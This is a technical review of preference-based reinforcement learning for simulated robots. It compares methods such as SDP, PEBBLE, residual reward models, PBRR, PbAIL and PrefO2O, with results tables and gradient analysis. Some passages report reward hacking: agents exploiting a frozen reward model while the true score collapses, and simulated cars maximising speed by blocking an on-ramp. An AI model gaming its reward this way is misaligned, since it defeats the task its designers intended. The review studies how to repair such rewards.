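Sixteen people took part in a study that compared SDP with PEBBLE. Seven taught Pendulum Swingup with 40 comparisons, twelve taught Cartpole Swingup with 48, and three of these people did both tasks. In both tasks the agent has to swing a pole up and balance it. Each participant taught one run of each algorithm, and a session took 1 to 1.5 hours.

SDP was significantly better than PEBBLE on both tasks, in either final performance or learning speed. On Cartpole Swingup, SDP did about as well with people as with the scripted teacher. This study is stronger evidence about human teachers than RIME's test with five students, because it involves more people and two tasks. It is still a small study on easy tasks, which Muslimani and Taylor chose because agents can learn them from few labels.

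The labels were probably also cleaner than an unguided person's would be, because participants watched examples of good and bad behaviour and received rules for difficult cases. For instance, they were to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher, even if both clips were bad, and to treat a rapidly spinning pole as worse than one that barely moved.

Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences by gender, age, education or background in computer science, and take this as a sign that non-experts can use the method. But twelve of the sixteen participants had a background in AI or machine learning, and only three came from outside computer science. On Pendulum Swingup, the average return was 328 ± 408 for participants from outside computer science and 642 ± 238 for the others. These intervals are so wide that a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

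### Which parts of SDP matter

Muslimani and Taylor tested the two phases separately, on Walker Walk with ratings and on Cheetah Run with comparisons. Pre-training the reward model alone and updating the agent alone both did worse than the full method. They show these results as curves, without final scores.

The clearest result comes from a version of SDP that left the reward model untrained. In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that assigning zero rewards to unlabelled data often works well, even without a learned reward model. Some of the zeros are wrong, but the agent gets more data, and the data is more varied. Muslimani and Taylor applied this idea by placing the random transitions in the buffer with zero rewards, training the agent on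 them, and then continuing with PEBBLE. On Walker Walk, this version reached 104 ± 46, compared with 490 ± 50 for full SDP and 174 ± 100 for PEBBLE.

In Yu and colleagues' setting, the agents also have data with real rewards, so a zero marks a transition as worse than those. The idea doesn't carry over to the SDP test because every stored reward is zero before the first query session, so the critic can't tell better transitions from worse ones. The first relabelling then replaces the zeros in the buffer. A pre-trained reward model can preserve the assumption after relabelling because the pre-training still affects its predictions.

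Setting all of a reward model's parameters to zero also makes it output zero, without any pre-training. This did much worse than pre-training, and Verma and Kambhampati also got poor returns with zero parameters in their gridworld. The failure is weak evidence about whether a flat start is useful, because a network with all its parameters at zero can hardly learn. Its hidden units all output zero, so the gradient for every connection is zero. Training could only change the constant in the last layer, but comparisons don't depend on that constant, so they give it no gradient either. Training a randomly initialised network to output zero avoids this problem because its parameters stay different from zero.

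In another test, Muslimani and Taylor fitted the reward model to 50,000 random vectors, each the length of a state and action combined and all labelled zero. The agent still had the real transitions in its buffer. Its final performance was significantly lower than when the reward model was fitted to real transitions. The zero labels therefore have to apply to states that the robot can actually reach, and lowering the network's outputs in general isn't enough.

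More data helped up to a point. On Walker Walk, SDP did worst with 5,000 transitions and better with 15,000 and 50,000. It also outperformed the base algorithm with 60, 100 and 200 ratings, and when the teacher made mistakes, including when 10% of labels were flipped in the experiments that used comparisons.

### When the zero label is wrong

Muslimani and Taylor checked the central assumption by plotting the true rewards of random behaviour on three tasks. Most were close to zero. No step earned more than 0.007 on Cheetah Run, but rewards reached 0.29 on Walker Walk and almost 1, the maximum possible, on Quadruped Walk.

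The labels of zero were thus nearly perfect on Cheetah Run, where SDP improved only one of four algorithms. On Quadruped Walk, where some labels had the maximum possible error, SDP improved three and more than doubled PEBBLE's return. Three tasks with different label budgets can't establish a pattern, but these results give no sign that SDP works better when its assumption is more accurate.

One reason could be that giving all the data the same wrong reward does limited damage when the reward model later learns from comparisons. Suppose one random clip of a walker earns 0.25 per step because the robot is briefly upright, and another earns 0.05 because it lies on the ground. Over 50 steps, the true sums are 12.5 and 2.5. After SDP's pre-training, the reward model gives both clips a sum near 0 and a 50% chance of winning the comparison. It should strongly favour the first clip, and one correct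 label pushes it in that direction. By contrast, a reward model fitted to novelty can start out strongly favouring the worse clip.

However, the reward model has lost, or never learned, the distinctions between better and worse steps within the poor data. A robot arm that moves steadily towards a button and misses it at the last moment gets a reward of zero for every step, including the useful ones. Such steps are rare in random behaviour but common in failed attempts by a partly trained agent. If the reward model then predicts slightly more than zero for unfamiliar states, the agent will abandon the good approach in favour of those states until preference comparisons correct the model.

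Labelling good data with zero reward is clearly harmful. SDP failed when Muslimani and Taylor used transitions from a fully trained Cheetah Run agent. The wrong labels also have to be temporary. On Walker Walk, performance suffered when they exempted the random data from relabelling, which kept its zeros fixed.

These findings leave two explanations for SDP's success. Muslimani and Taylor describe the pre-trained reward model as pessimistic, meaning that it has learned to rate poor behaviour below everything else. But every training target is zero, so the model could fit the data perfectly by predicting zero everywhere, without learning that other states are better. The other explanation is that SDP removes the random preferences that Verma and Kambhampati observed, and that any constant target would be enough to do this.

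On most tasks, SDP used an output layer that strongly compresses negative values, so zero was close to the lowest possible prediction and unfamiliar states could only score higher. On Walker Walk, Hammer and Drawer Open, the listed settings give a layer with outputs between −1 and 1, where zero is in the middle. SDP improved eleven of the twelve comparisons on those three tasks, which is weak evidence that it doesn't need zero to be near the lowest possible prediction. However, the failure with expert data fits pessimism well, although that data also left the model's predictions for ordinary clumsy behaviour unchanged.

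A direct test would be to label the random transitions with 0.5 or 1 and keep everything else the same, including the agent update. If the gains remained, pessimism would not be the cause. The constant could still affect the critic, however, because a new critic usually starts with values near zero and would be slow to reach the values of 50 or 100 that those rewards imply.

### The effect on the transition gap

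Muslimani and Taylor did not measure the drop at the start of online feedback. They tested each agent every 10,000 steps and compared final performance and the area under the curve. A short dip would have little effect on either measure. On Walker Walk, where training lasts 500,000 steps, SDP's area exceeded PEBBLE's by about 10,900 points, with the area taken as the sum of the test scores. A fall of 100 points that lasted 20,000 steps would change the area by only about 200.

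SDP could plausibly reduce the drop, since its agent already learns from the reward model before the first query session and its critic starts from values near zero. The drop could also be small only because the policy has learned little that the first labels could destroy. The published results show only that SDP learns faster after the transition. Learning curves with frequent tests around the first query session would show whether the transition itself is smoother.

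## Starting from demonstrations or a hand-written reward, and the change of loss function

Unlike an exploration reward or a constant zero, demonstrations and rough hand-written reward functions contain information about the task, so either one lets a reward model rank behaviour sensibly before the first query session. But fitting a reward to demonstrations often takes a different loss function from fitting it to comparisons, and in one experiment the reward model almost stopped learning when the loss changed.

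### Demonstrations as imitation and as labels

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used recordings of an expert game tester in two ways. The agent imitated them, and the program also turned them into extra comparisons for the reward model. The agent learns by deep Q-learning, so it has no separate policy network and almost always takes the action that the critic values most. Training on each of nine games ran as follows:

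1. The critic trains on 20,000 batches of demonstrations. One part of its loss pushes the value of the expert's action above the values of all other actions, which makes the agent imitate the expert.
2. The agent plays, and a teacher compares 500 pairs of clips from that play. Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
3. In some experiments, the program pairs each of those 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as the better one. This adds 1,000 labels without any work for the teacher.
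4. The reward model trains on 50,000 batches of these labels.
5. The critic trains on another 60,000 batches of demonstrations, now with rewards from the reward model.
6. The online phase begins. The teacher labels another 6,300 pairs over 50 million steps.

The automatic labels have the same form as the teacher's, so the reward model uses the cross-entropy loss on comparisons throughout. The fifth step also lets the critic adjust to the learned reward before the agent acts on it, which PEBBLE doesn't do. This could well soften the transition, but Ibarz and colleagues report no run without that step, and their main results are scores at the end of training.

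Most experiments used a scripted teacher and three runs per condition. Imitation followed by preferences beat imitation alone on every game except Private Eye, and on six games it did so even with the fewest labels, about 1,100. The two uses of the demonstrations had rather different effects:

| Game | Adding imitation to preferences | Adding automatic labels as well |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | Large gain | Gain |
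| Private Eye | Large gain | Gain |
| Hero | Large gain | Gain |
| Q*bert | Large gain | No significant difference |
| Breakout | No significant difference | Loss |
| Enduro | Loss | No significant difference |

Demonstrations helped most in games where an untrained agent rarely scores. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without demonstrations made no progress. On Q*bert, agents trained with demonstrations and 1,100 labels scored higher than agents trained with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement.

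The losses came from games where the expert played badly. In Breakout, the expert averaged 38 points and never used the high-scoring strategy of tunnelling behind the wall, so the automatic labels trained the reward model to prefer mediocre play. In Enduro, every trained agent outscored the expert, and imitating the expert held them back.

Ibarz and colleagues tested imitation with and without automatic labels, but not automatic labels without imitation, so we can't tell whether a better first reward model would help an agent that starts from random play, as in PEBBLE. They also tried starting the reward model's image layers from a network trained on photographs, which made slightly better use of the labels on a few games. Copying the policy's parameters into the reward model made training unstable.

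A good initial reward model is also not enough. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent on it. The new agent never did significantly better than one trained with online comparisons. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, because it found behaviour that raised the predicted reward while the true score collapsed. The online runs showed no lasting collapse of this kind.

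### Fine-tuning that stalls

Another way to use demonstrations is to fit a reward network to them and then continue training it on preferences. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues tried this on Button Press with 50 demonstrations in *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They learned the initial reward with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a discriminator to tell the expert's transitions from the agent's and derives a reward from the discriminator.

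With preference fine-tuning, the agent reached a success rate of only 20% after 1 million steps. When Cao and colleagues kept the same imitation reward fixed and trained a second network to correct it, the agent reached 100%.

Their PEBBLE runs on Button Press started from a randomly initialized reward model, with no demonstrations, and ended at 94% with 5,000 labels. The fine-tuned model was apparently worse than having no warm start.

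In a 2026 revision of the paper, Cao and colleagues measured the size of the reward model's gradient before and after the switch from demonstrations to comparisons. It fell to near zero as soon as the loss changed, at 400,000 steps, and the reward model stopped updating. They explain that squared error on demonstrations and cross-entropy on comparisons produce gradients of different scale and direction, so the switch is not a smooth continuation of the same problem.

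The pre-training loss may not have been squared error. The text describes it that way, but the caption of the gradient plot mentions AIRL, whose discriminator is normally trained with a cross-entropy loss. If AIRL was used, the model went from classifying single transitions to comparing pairs of segments, with much the same kind of loss before and after.

The network hardly changed during fine-tuning, so the new training can't have erased much of what it learned before, which is a common worry about fine-tuning. The agent was probably following something close to the original imitation reward, which is a poor guide without corrections.

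### How the gradient can vanish

Suppose the reward model ends in a tanh layer, which squeezes an unlimited number $z$ into a reward $\hat r=\tanh z$ between −1 and 1. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the answer the teacher chose. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss on that label is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=-(1-p)\left(\sum_{\text{preferred}}(1-\hat r_t^2)\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial\theta}-\sum_{\text{rejected}}(1-\hat r_t^2)\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

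The factor $1-p$ shrinks when the model is confident and right. With a difference of 0.1 per step between two 50-step segments, $p$ is again 99.3%, so the factor is only 0.007 for a label that agrees with the model and 0.993 for one that disagrees, compared with 0.5 when the model is undecided. If 1% of labels disagree this strongly, they contribute more to the total gradient than the other 99%. The whole gradient can vanish in this way only if the model agrees with practically every label.

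The factor $1-\hat r_t^2$ comes from the tanh layer. At an output of 0.99 it is 0.02, so only 2% of the gradient passes through, whether or not the prediction matches the label. If the model gives every step of both segments a reward of −0.99, the two sums are equal, $p$ is 50%, and the combined factor is 0.01. A saturated model can therefore barely update even when it predicts no preference between the segments.

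The run that kept the imitation reward fixed and trained a correction network succeeded. If both runs used the imitation reward at the same scale, they began with the same predictions and the same values of $1-p$, so confident predictions alone can't have stopped the fine-tuned network from learning. The problem was more likely in the pre-trained network itself, possibly a saturated output. But Cao and colleagues plotted only the size of the gradient, and confirming saturation would also require the outputs.

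The optimiser could make matters worse. Adam, which trained the AIRL reward, divides each update by a running average of the gradient's recent size, so a small gradient can still produce normal-sized steps. But that average changes slowly. If the gradient falls to a hundredth of its old size and Adam carries its state across the switch, the old gradients dominate the average for about 9,200 updates at the listed setting of 0.999.

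So the data support a vanishing gradient, and they suggest that the problem lay more in the network than in the reward it had learned. They don't show that the change of loss was the cause. To show that, Cao and colleagues would need a second network pre-trained on the same demonstrations with the comparison loss.

### A fixed prior with a learned correction

The successful alternative, which Cao and colleagues call a residual reward model, adds two terms:

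$$\hat r(s,a)=r^0(s,a)+r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

The prior $r^0$ is available before training and never changes. It can be a hand-written formula or a reward learned from demonstrations. The correction $r'$ is a new network trained on comparisons, and it takes the prior's value as one of its inputs.

The form follows from Bayes' rule if one assumes that the true reward lies near the prior, with a normal distribution of variance $\sigma^2$ around it. The most probable reward given the labels then minimises the usual loss plus a penalty on the correction:

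$$L+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}(r')^2$$

With few labels, the penalty dominates and the reward stays close to the prior. More labels can allow larger corrections. In practice, Cao and colleagues drop the penalty and limit the correction with a tanh layer. This is a looser restriction because corrections of any size up to 1 now carry no penalty.

Cao and colleagues also drop PEBBLE's exploration phase. The agent follows the prior from its first training steps, so it never switches from seeking novelty to pursuing a task. At the first query session, its reward changes only by the correction. This should reduce the performance drop at the transition, though a large early correction could still destabilize the critic, and the published scores don't measure the drop. With the prior set to zero, the method did slightly worse than PEBBLE, which they attribute to the missing exploration.

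They tested four priors on robot-arm tasks. One is minus the distance from the hand to the object, another is minus the distance from the object to its target, and the third is their sum. The fourth is the imitation reward. The 2025 version of the paper gives these final success rates with reduced feedback:

| Method | Button Press, 5,000 labels | Button Press, 2,000 | Button Press, 1,000 | Sweep Into, 5,000 |
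|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 93.6% | 85.3% | 59.0% | 38.0% |
| Hand to object | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| Object to target | 97.0% | 95.5% | 83.5% | 62.5% |
| Both distances | 97.0% | 98.0% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Imitation reward | 71.3% | 76.3% | 45.6% | 79.3% |

The sum of both distances is more than a rough guess, since Cao and colleagues found that agents can learn most of these tasks from it without any preferences. Its high scores are therefore weak evidence that the correction helps. The hand-to-object distance is a fairer test because it contains nothing about pressing a button or pushing an object into a hole. With 1,000 labels, it still raised success on Button Press from 59% to 96%. Cao and colleagues conclude that a prior should reward the first stage of a task. Once the arm has reached the object, it soon produces clips in which the object moves, which gives the teacher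 something to compare.

The imitation reward did much better than PEBBLE on Sweep Into, but worse on Button Press at all three label budgets. Its 100% in the fine-tuning comparison is therefore not typical, and the 80-point gap probably exaggerates what a fixed prior gains from demonstrations.

Wrong labels remain a problem. When the teacher flipped 10% of its answers on Button Press, success averaged over the whole of training was 18% for PEBBLE and 34% with the hand-to-object prior, compared with 91% for an agent with the true reward. The PEBBLE figure is surprisingly low, because Cheng and colleagues reported a final success rate of 93% for PEBBLE on this task at the same error rate. Averaging over training explains only part of the difference, since PEBBLE's average without errors was 71%.

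In one test, Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the sum of both distances, so that the prior rewarded the arm for staying away. An agent that followed only this reward failed, but one that also had a learned correction reached 100% success on Door Unlock, though more slowly than PEBBLE. The reward model's rankings were nearly 100% correct within 50,000 steps, or about 500 labels at the usual rate. This fits the gradient formula, because a confidently wrong prior makes $1-p$ close to 1 on almost every label. The correction network also receives the prior as an input, so it can easily learn to cancel the prior. A correction between −1 and 1 can reverse a difference of almost 2 per step between two states, but it could not fix a badly wrong prior on a larger scale.

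The revision adds priors written by a language model, and these were the strongest on the robot-arm tasks. But on a locomotion task, one of them rewarded the robot for not moving, and learning was slower than with a simple reward for an upright torso.

The evidence from outside the simulator is encouraging but limited. Cao and colleagues trained policies in simulation with scripted labels, then transferred them to a physical arm. In three runs of 20 trials each, the arm succeeded at a task called Pick-and-Reach 95% of the time with the hand-to-object prior and never with PEBBLE. On the simpler Push task, the success rates were 95% and 90%. In a separate study, five volunteers labelled the clips, but the screen showed each clip's true return as a reference for close pairs, which people don't have on a real task. Most of the volunteers still sometimes preferred the clip with the lower return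 because the other looked clumsy.

### When the hand-written reward leads the agent astray

A hand-written reward based on distance to an object is incomplete but mostly harmless. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tests hand-written rewards that produce harmful behaviour. In its traffic simulation, for example, self-driving cars that maximise mean speed block the on-ramp so that no other car can merge. Like the residual model, its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), learns a correction $g$ and adds it to a fixed reward, but it uses a different loss and has the teacher compare different behaviour.

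The loss rests on the idea that most faulty rewards are too generous somewhere. Suppose the hand-written reward gives a bad run 15 points and a better one 13. The correction could raise the better run by 3 or lower the bad one by 3, and the comparison loss is indifferent between the two. PBRR adds two penalties that settle the matter:

$$L_{\text{PBRR}}=L+\lambda_1\,\overline{\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]}_{\text{correctly ranked}}+\lambda_2\,\overline{\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]}_{\text{wrongly ranked}}$$

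Here $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run $\tau$, and bars denote averages over pairs. The first penalty discourages any correction where the original reward already ranks the pair correctly. The second discourages raising the preferred run's reward where the ranking is wrong, so the correction mostly lowers the other run's reward. The weights on both penalties shrink over time, so enough labels can still outweigh the assumption.

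In PBRR, the teacher compares runs of the current policy with runs of a separate reference policy, such as an imitation of a few human drivers. The reference runs provide contrast, because if every car the agent controls blocks the ramp, clips of the agent alone all show the same fault and the teacher has nothing better to prefer. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, and in a further test PBRR matched or beat the other methods with a randomly initialised one.

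Across traffic control, glucose monitoring, pandemic policy and a small gridworld, PBRR matched or outperformed every alternative, including a residual reward model. Each result averages three runs. Ablations show that PBRR's loss and its way of choosing comparisons both matter. With the ordinary comparison loss, PBRR was less stable and earned less reward on all four tasks. The residual model with PBRR's loss but its own way of choosing comparisons used labels less efficiently than PBRR on every task except traffic control.

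By contrast, the residual model succeeded with a negated prior, probably because the early robot arm still moved enough to produce both better and worse clips. An agent that has fully learned to exploit a faulty reward may not produce that variety. PBRR's scripted teacher also ranks complete runs, which last 5,760 steps in the glucose task. A person would find that much harder than comparing two clips of a few seconds, so the label counts in the two papers aren't comparable.

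### Why other warm starts tolerate a new loss

RIME and SDP also fit the reward model by squared error before switching to cross-entropy, and both report gains, so switching between these losses doesn't always stop a reward model from learning. The switch might still do some harm. Neither method has a version that uses cross-entropy throughout, so the reported gains don't rule this out.

The most plausible difference is the size and spread of the targets. SDP's zero targets make the model predict even odds for each pair, so $1-p$ is 0.5. On the tasks where its outputs range from −1 to 1, a tanh layer also passes the whole gradient at zero. RIME scales its targets to a standard deviation of about a third, where the layer still passes 89%. Labels that contradict the RIME model's predictions also keep the gradients large. A discriminator's loss, by contrast, falls as its outputs for the expert's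 and the agent's transitions move further apart, so training pushes those outputs to extremes.

Pre-training also differs in length. RIME's reward model takes at most about 9,000 training steps before the switch, while the AIRL schedule listed by Cao and colleagues has about 40,000 updates for 400,000 environment steps. But long training can't be harmful on its own. Ibarz and colleagues ran 50,000 batches of 16 pairs on at most 1,500 labels, more than 500 passes through the data, and their reward models kept learning from later comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues never changed the loss, and they used dropout, input noise and other measures to prevent overfitting.

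Narrow demonstrations could be driving the reward model's outputs to extremes. RIME and SDP pre-train on the robot's own early behaviour, which resembles the clips in the first query session, whereas fifty successful button presses look nothing like those clips. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that a reward model can easily separate demonstrations from the agent's behaviour, so it reaches a low loss on demonstrations faster than on preferences. The paper recommends at most a few passes when training on demonstrations alone. Its own method stops each round of reward training once the loss has changed by less than 10% three times in a row.

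A model that has learned only this separation may give all of the agent's clumsy attempts the same very low reward. It then can't rank them, and its saturated output keeps it from learning to. One-sided labels alone wouldn't make the gradient vanish, but they might when combined with long training and an unrestrained loss. The automatic labels on Atari were just as one-sided, but they made up only 1,000 of 7,800 labels by the end, and the teacher's first 500 labels already compared the agent's clips with each other.

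One could test this directly by pre-training four reward models, two with squared error and two with the comparison loss, on the same 50 demonstrations and the same clips of the agent, for the same number of updates. Within each pair, small targets or soft labels would keep one model's outputs near zero, while the other's would grow towards −1 and 1. All four would then train on identical preferences with a fresh optimiser. If both models with large outputs stalled, the cause would be saturation. If both squared-error models stalled, the cause would be the change of loss. Repeating the test with pre-training data from the agent alone would show how much the narrow demonstrations contribute.

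Another check takes less work because it needs only the stalled model. Multiplying the parameters of its last layer by 0.4 leaves the ranking of individual states unchanged, but it lowers an output of 0.99 to 0.79 and raises the share of the gradient that passes through the tanh layer from 2% to 38%. If the model then starts learning from preferences again, its outputs were saturated.

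## Starting from stored preferences and adding fresh ones

A team that has trained robots before may still have its old comparisons, though they may have been made by different people, on different behaviour or for different tasks. A reward model can learn from stored and fresh comparisons with the same loss, which avoids the change of loss that may have stalled the model pre-trained on demonstrations. But once fresh labels arrive, the team has to decide how much weight to give the old ones.

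If $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss on one comparison, the simplest rule gives every old label the same weight $w$:

$$L=w\sum_{\text{old}}\ell+\sum_{\text{new}}\ell$$

With $w=1$, the old labels can determine the fit simply because there are more of them. If 80 of 100 old labels favour an upright walker over a fast one, and 18 of 20 new labels favour the fast one, the best fit to the pooled labels gives the upright walker a 68% chance of being preferred. The fast walker becomes the more likely choice only if $w$ is below about 0.27. With $w=0$, the old labels affect the model only through its initial parameters.

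### Old labels on unfamiliar behaviour

In *Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences*, Zhang, Bao and Kashima (2024) studied the extreme case in which no fresh labels arrive. For each of seven simulated robot tasks, they stored 50 runs by weak policies that reached about 20% of a fully trained agent's performance. They cut one clip from each run, 60 steps long on most tasks, and a scripted teacher compared all 1,225 possible pairs. All 1,225 answers follow from a single ranking of the 50 clips, so together they contain at most 214 bits of information.

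The baseline fits a reward model to these labels, freezes it, and trains a SAC agent on it for 1 million steps. On Pusher, where a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a target, the agent's true return was about −220, far worse than a random policy's −59. In the stored runs, the arm is already close to the cylinder. A new agent's arm moves all over the workspace, mostly far from the cylinder, and the labels don't cover those positions.

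Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation directly. They ran ten versions of the agent from early in training and, for each version, compared the ranking of its runs by predicted return with the ranking by true return. On Pusher and on Ant, a four-legged robot, the frozen reward model failed to rank the runs correctly. This is better evidence than a low final score, which could also come from a poor critic, but it doesn't show how the model would have done with a few fresh labels.

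### Comparisons between the agent and the stored data

Their remedy is to generate additional comparisons without a teacher. The program draws one state and action $x$ from the stored runs and another, $x'$, from the agent's replay buffer, and records the stored one as better. The reward model trains on these virtual preferences together with the real ones:

$$L_{\text{virtual}}=-\mathbb E\big[\ln\sigma\big(\hat r(x)-\hat r(x')\big)\big]$$

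Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the Bradley-Terry probability for a difference of $z$. Ibarz and colleagues had already paired demonstrations with the agent's clips on Atari, but only once, before online learning. Zhang and colleagues keep drawing new pairs throughout training, so the reward model always has labels on the agent's current behavior.

The obvious flaw is that the agent should eventually outperform the weak stored runs, and from then on many virtual labels are wrong. A second network therefore estimates the reliability $q$ of each label. The probability of the recorded answer becomes

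$$q\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x)-\hat r(x')\big)+(1-q)\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x')-\hat r(x)\big)$$

With $q=1$ the label counts in full. With $q=0.5$ the expression is 0.5 whatever the rewards are, so the label has no effect on the reward model. With $q$ below 0.5 the label counts as evidence in favour of the agent's behaviour. The reliability network receives the difference in predicted reward and the number of the run that $x'$ came from, since later runs are more likely to beat the stored ones.

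The full method, PbAIL, also starts the policy by imitating the stored runs. The scores below are means over five runs, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and SAC trained on the true reward for 5 million steps scores 1. The last column shows SAC trained on the true reward for 1 million steps, the same number as the other agents.

| Task | Stored runs | Frozen reward model | Frozen model and imitation | Virtual labels, all trusted | Full PbAIL | True reward |
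|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.23 | −0.35 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Walker2d | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Hopper | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Pusher | 0.37 | −4.23 | −4.55 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Swimmer | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.64 |

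When the reward model is trained as if every virtual label were correct, the agent performs about as well as the stored runs on six tasks and fails on Walker2d. We would expect this from a reward that is always higher for the stored behaviour. With the reliability estimate, the agent does better, except on Swimmer.

Imitation can't explain the improvement on Pusher, because imitation with a frozen reward model failed just as badly as the frozen model alone. PbAIL's three scores that are higher than those of SAC on the true reward are less impressive because PbAIL starts from stored behaviour, which SAC doesn't have.

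The real labels still matter. With 300 comparisons of 25 clips, PbAIL's score fell from 0.76 to 0.14 on HalfCheetah and from 0.58 to 0.15 on Walker2d, both lower than the stored runs. As with RIME's filter, the reliability estimate also depends on the reward model's own predictions, so a bad reward model could make the second network trust the wrong labels.

### Old tasks as a starting point

The stored labels in that study were at least for the right task, whereas Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used labels from other tasks with the same robot. A reward model for opening windows is wrong for opening doors, but both tasks reward the arm for reaching an object and moving it.

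Ordinary pre-training would look for parameters that fit the old labels. Hejna and Sadigh look instead for parameters $\psi$ that fit each task well after a small amount of further training on it. They use MAML, a standard algorithm for this kind of meta-learning:

$$\psi\leftarrow\psi-\eta\,\nabla_\psi\sum_i L\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla L(\psi,\mathcal D_i),\;\mathcal D_i\big)$$

The inner step, of size $\alpha$, adapts the model to the labels $\mathcal D_i$ of one old task. The outer step, of size $\eta$, then changes the starting point so that the adapted models do better across all the tasks.

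On the new task, each query session works as follows:

1. The program picks pairs on which an ensemble of reward networks disagrees, and the teacher labels them.
2. The reward model returns to its pre-trained parameters $\psi$.
3. It trains on all the labels collected so far for the new task, and no others.
4. SAC continues with rewards from the adapted model.

The old and new labels therefore never appear in the same loss. Returning to $\psi$ also keeps the first fresh batch from having the lasting influence it could have in PEBBLE.

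Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained on ten Meta-World tasks and tested on six others, with a scripted teacher and five runs per method. They gave each test task a twentieth of the labels that PEBBLE had originally used, so Drawer Open got about 1,250 instead of 25,000. Their few-shot method reached close to 100% success on almost all the tasks and matched SAC trained on the true reward, except on Button Press. PEBBLE learned no useful policy with so few labels. With half that many labels, the few-shot method did nearly as well on Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into.

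The most informative baseline started from the same pre-trained parameters but then trained as PEBBLE does, without returning to them. It generally beat PEBBLE but fell short of the full method, so a good starting point helps and repeated adaptation helps further. The baseline also used the Adam optimiser instead of the method's adaptation steps, which may explain part of the difference. Hejna and Sadigh didn't test a model pre-trained on the same labels in the ordinary way, so these results don't show whether meta-learning is necessary.

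The returns to $\psi$ made less difference on a locomotion task, where the robot had to run at 1.5 metres per second after pre-training on ten other speeds between 0.25 and 2.75. The full method needed only about 100 labels, while 1,000 were far from enough for PEBBLE. The baseline without the returns did about as well as the full method, though its final performance was slightly worse under two of three labelling schedules. Perhaps the first fresh labels do less damage when the old tasks are this similar to the new one.

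The old dataset contained 1.5 million comparisons, all labeled using the true rewards. Each of the ten Meta-World tasks had 25 variations, with 6,000 labels per variation. The twenty-fold reduction in labels applies only to the new task, so it is useful if a team already has a large archive or can generate one in simulation.

Tests with people were small. One expert user trained agents on four tasks. PEBBLE failed completely on Window Close but made real progress on Door Close, probably because the arm can close a door by slamming into it. The pre-trained reward encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, and Hejna and Sadigh cite this task as a case where pre-training hindered the reward model. On Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, four users gave 48 labels per policy. The few-shot method did better for every user, and its performance began to decline only when fewer than 75% of a user's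 answers agreed with the true reward.

On a physical arm, few-shot policies trained in simulation with scripted labels got closer to their targets than PEBBLE's did. But in the reaching task they still stopped about 6 cm from the goal on average, outside the 2.5 cm threshold for success.

### Weighting each old label by how well it fits

Meta-learning uses every old task to set the starting point, whether or not that task resembles the new one. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much to trust each transferred label. It uses 100 human comparisons for each old task and none for the new one.

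Before online learning, three networks train together on the old labels. The first, an encoder, turns each clip into a short vector. The second learns which differences between two such vectors occur in the old comparisons, and compresses those differences into a common space meant to look the same for every task. The third, a reward model, scores a clip from its vector. Each task has its own input layer, so the tasks can involve different robots.

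On the new task, the encoder and reward model carry over and keep learning, while the network for differences stays fixed. PrefO2O then labels pairs of the agent's clips in four steps:

1. It represents each new pair by the difference between its two clips.
2. It matches new pairs with old ones by optimal transport, a method that spreads each new pair's weight over several old pairs. The version used here compares distances within each set, so neighbouring new pairs tend to match neighbouring old pairs.
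3. The matched old pairs vote on the new label, in proportion to the strength of the match.
4. The label enters the Bradley-Terry loss with a confidence weight.

For new pair $j$, that weight is

$$w_j=\max_y \bar p_{j,y}\;\times\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{D_j}{\bar D}\right)$$

Here $\bar p_{j,y}$ is the share of the vote for answer $y$. $D_j$ is the fixed network's error in compressing and reconstructing the difference, and $\bar D$ is its average error on the old pairs. A large $D_j$ means the old comparisons contain nothing much like this pair. If 70% of the vote favours the first clip and the error is average, the weight is $0.7\times e^{-1}=0.26$. If the error is twice the average, the weight drops to 0.09.

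The vote alone is a rather weak safeguard. With three possible answers (first, second or tie), the top answer gets at least a third of the vote, so the vote can cut a label's weight by two thirds at most. Most of the protection has to come from the reconstruction error.

Matching by distances also risks reversing every label. If the two clips in every new pair swapped places, the differences would all change sign but the distances between them could stay the same, so the reversed match might fit about as well as the correct one. The labels were fairly accurate in the experiments, so something in the data or the networks apparently breaks this symmetry, but Wang and colleagues don't analyse it.

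The experiments covered five Meta-World tasks, two arm tasks from the Robosuite simulator, and Walker Walk, with five runs each. For Walker Walk, the old labels came from standing and running. PrefO2O outperformed all the transfer baselines. It also matched or beat agents given scripted labels on the new task, and sometimes those given the true reward. When the old tasks came from a different robot, success fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points. Most results appear as learning curves, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

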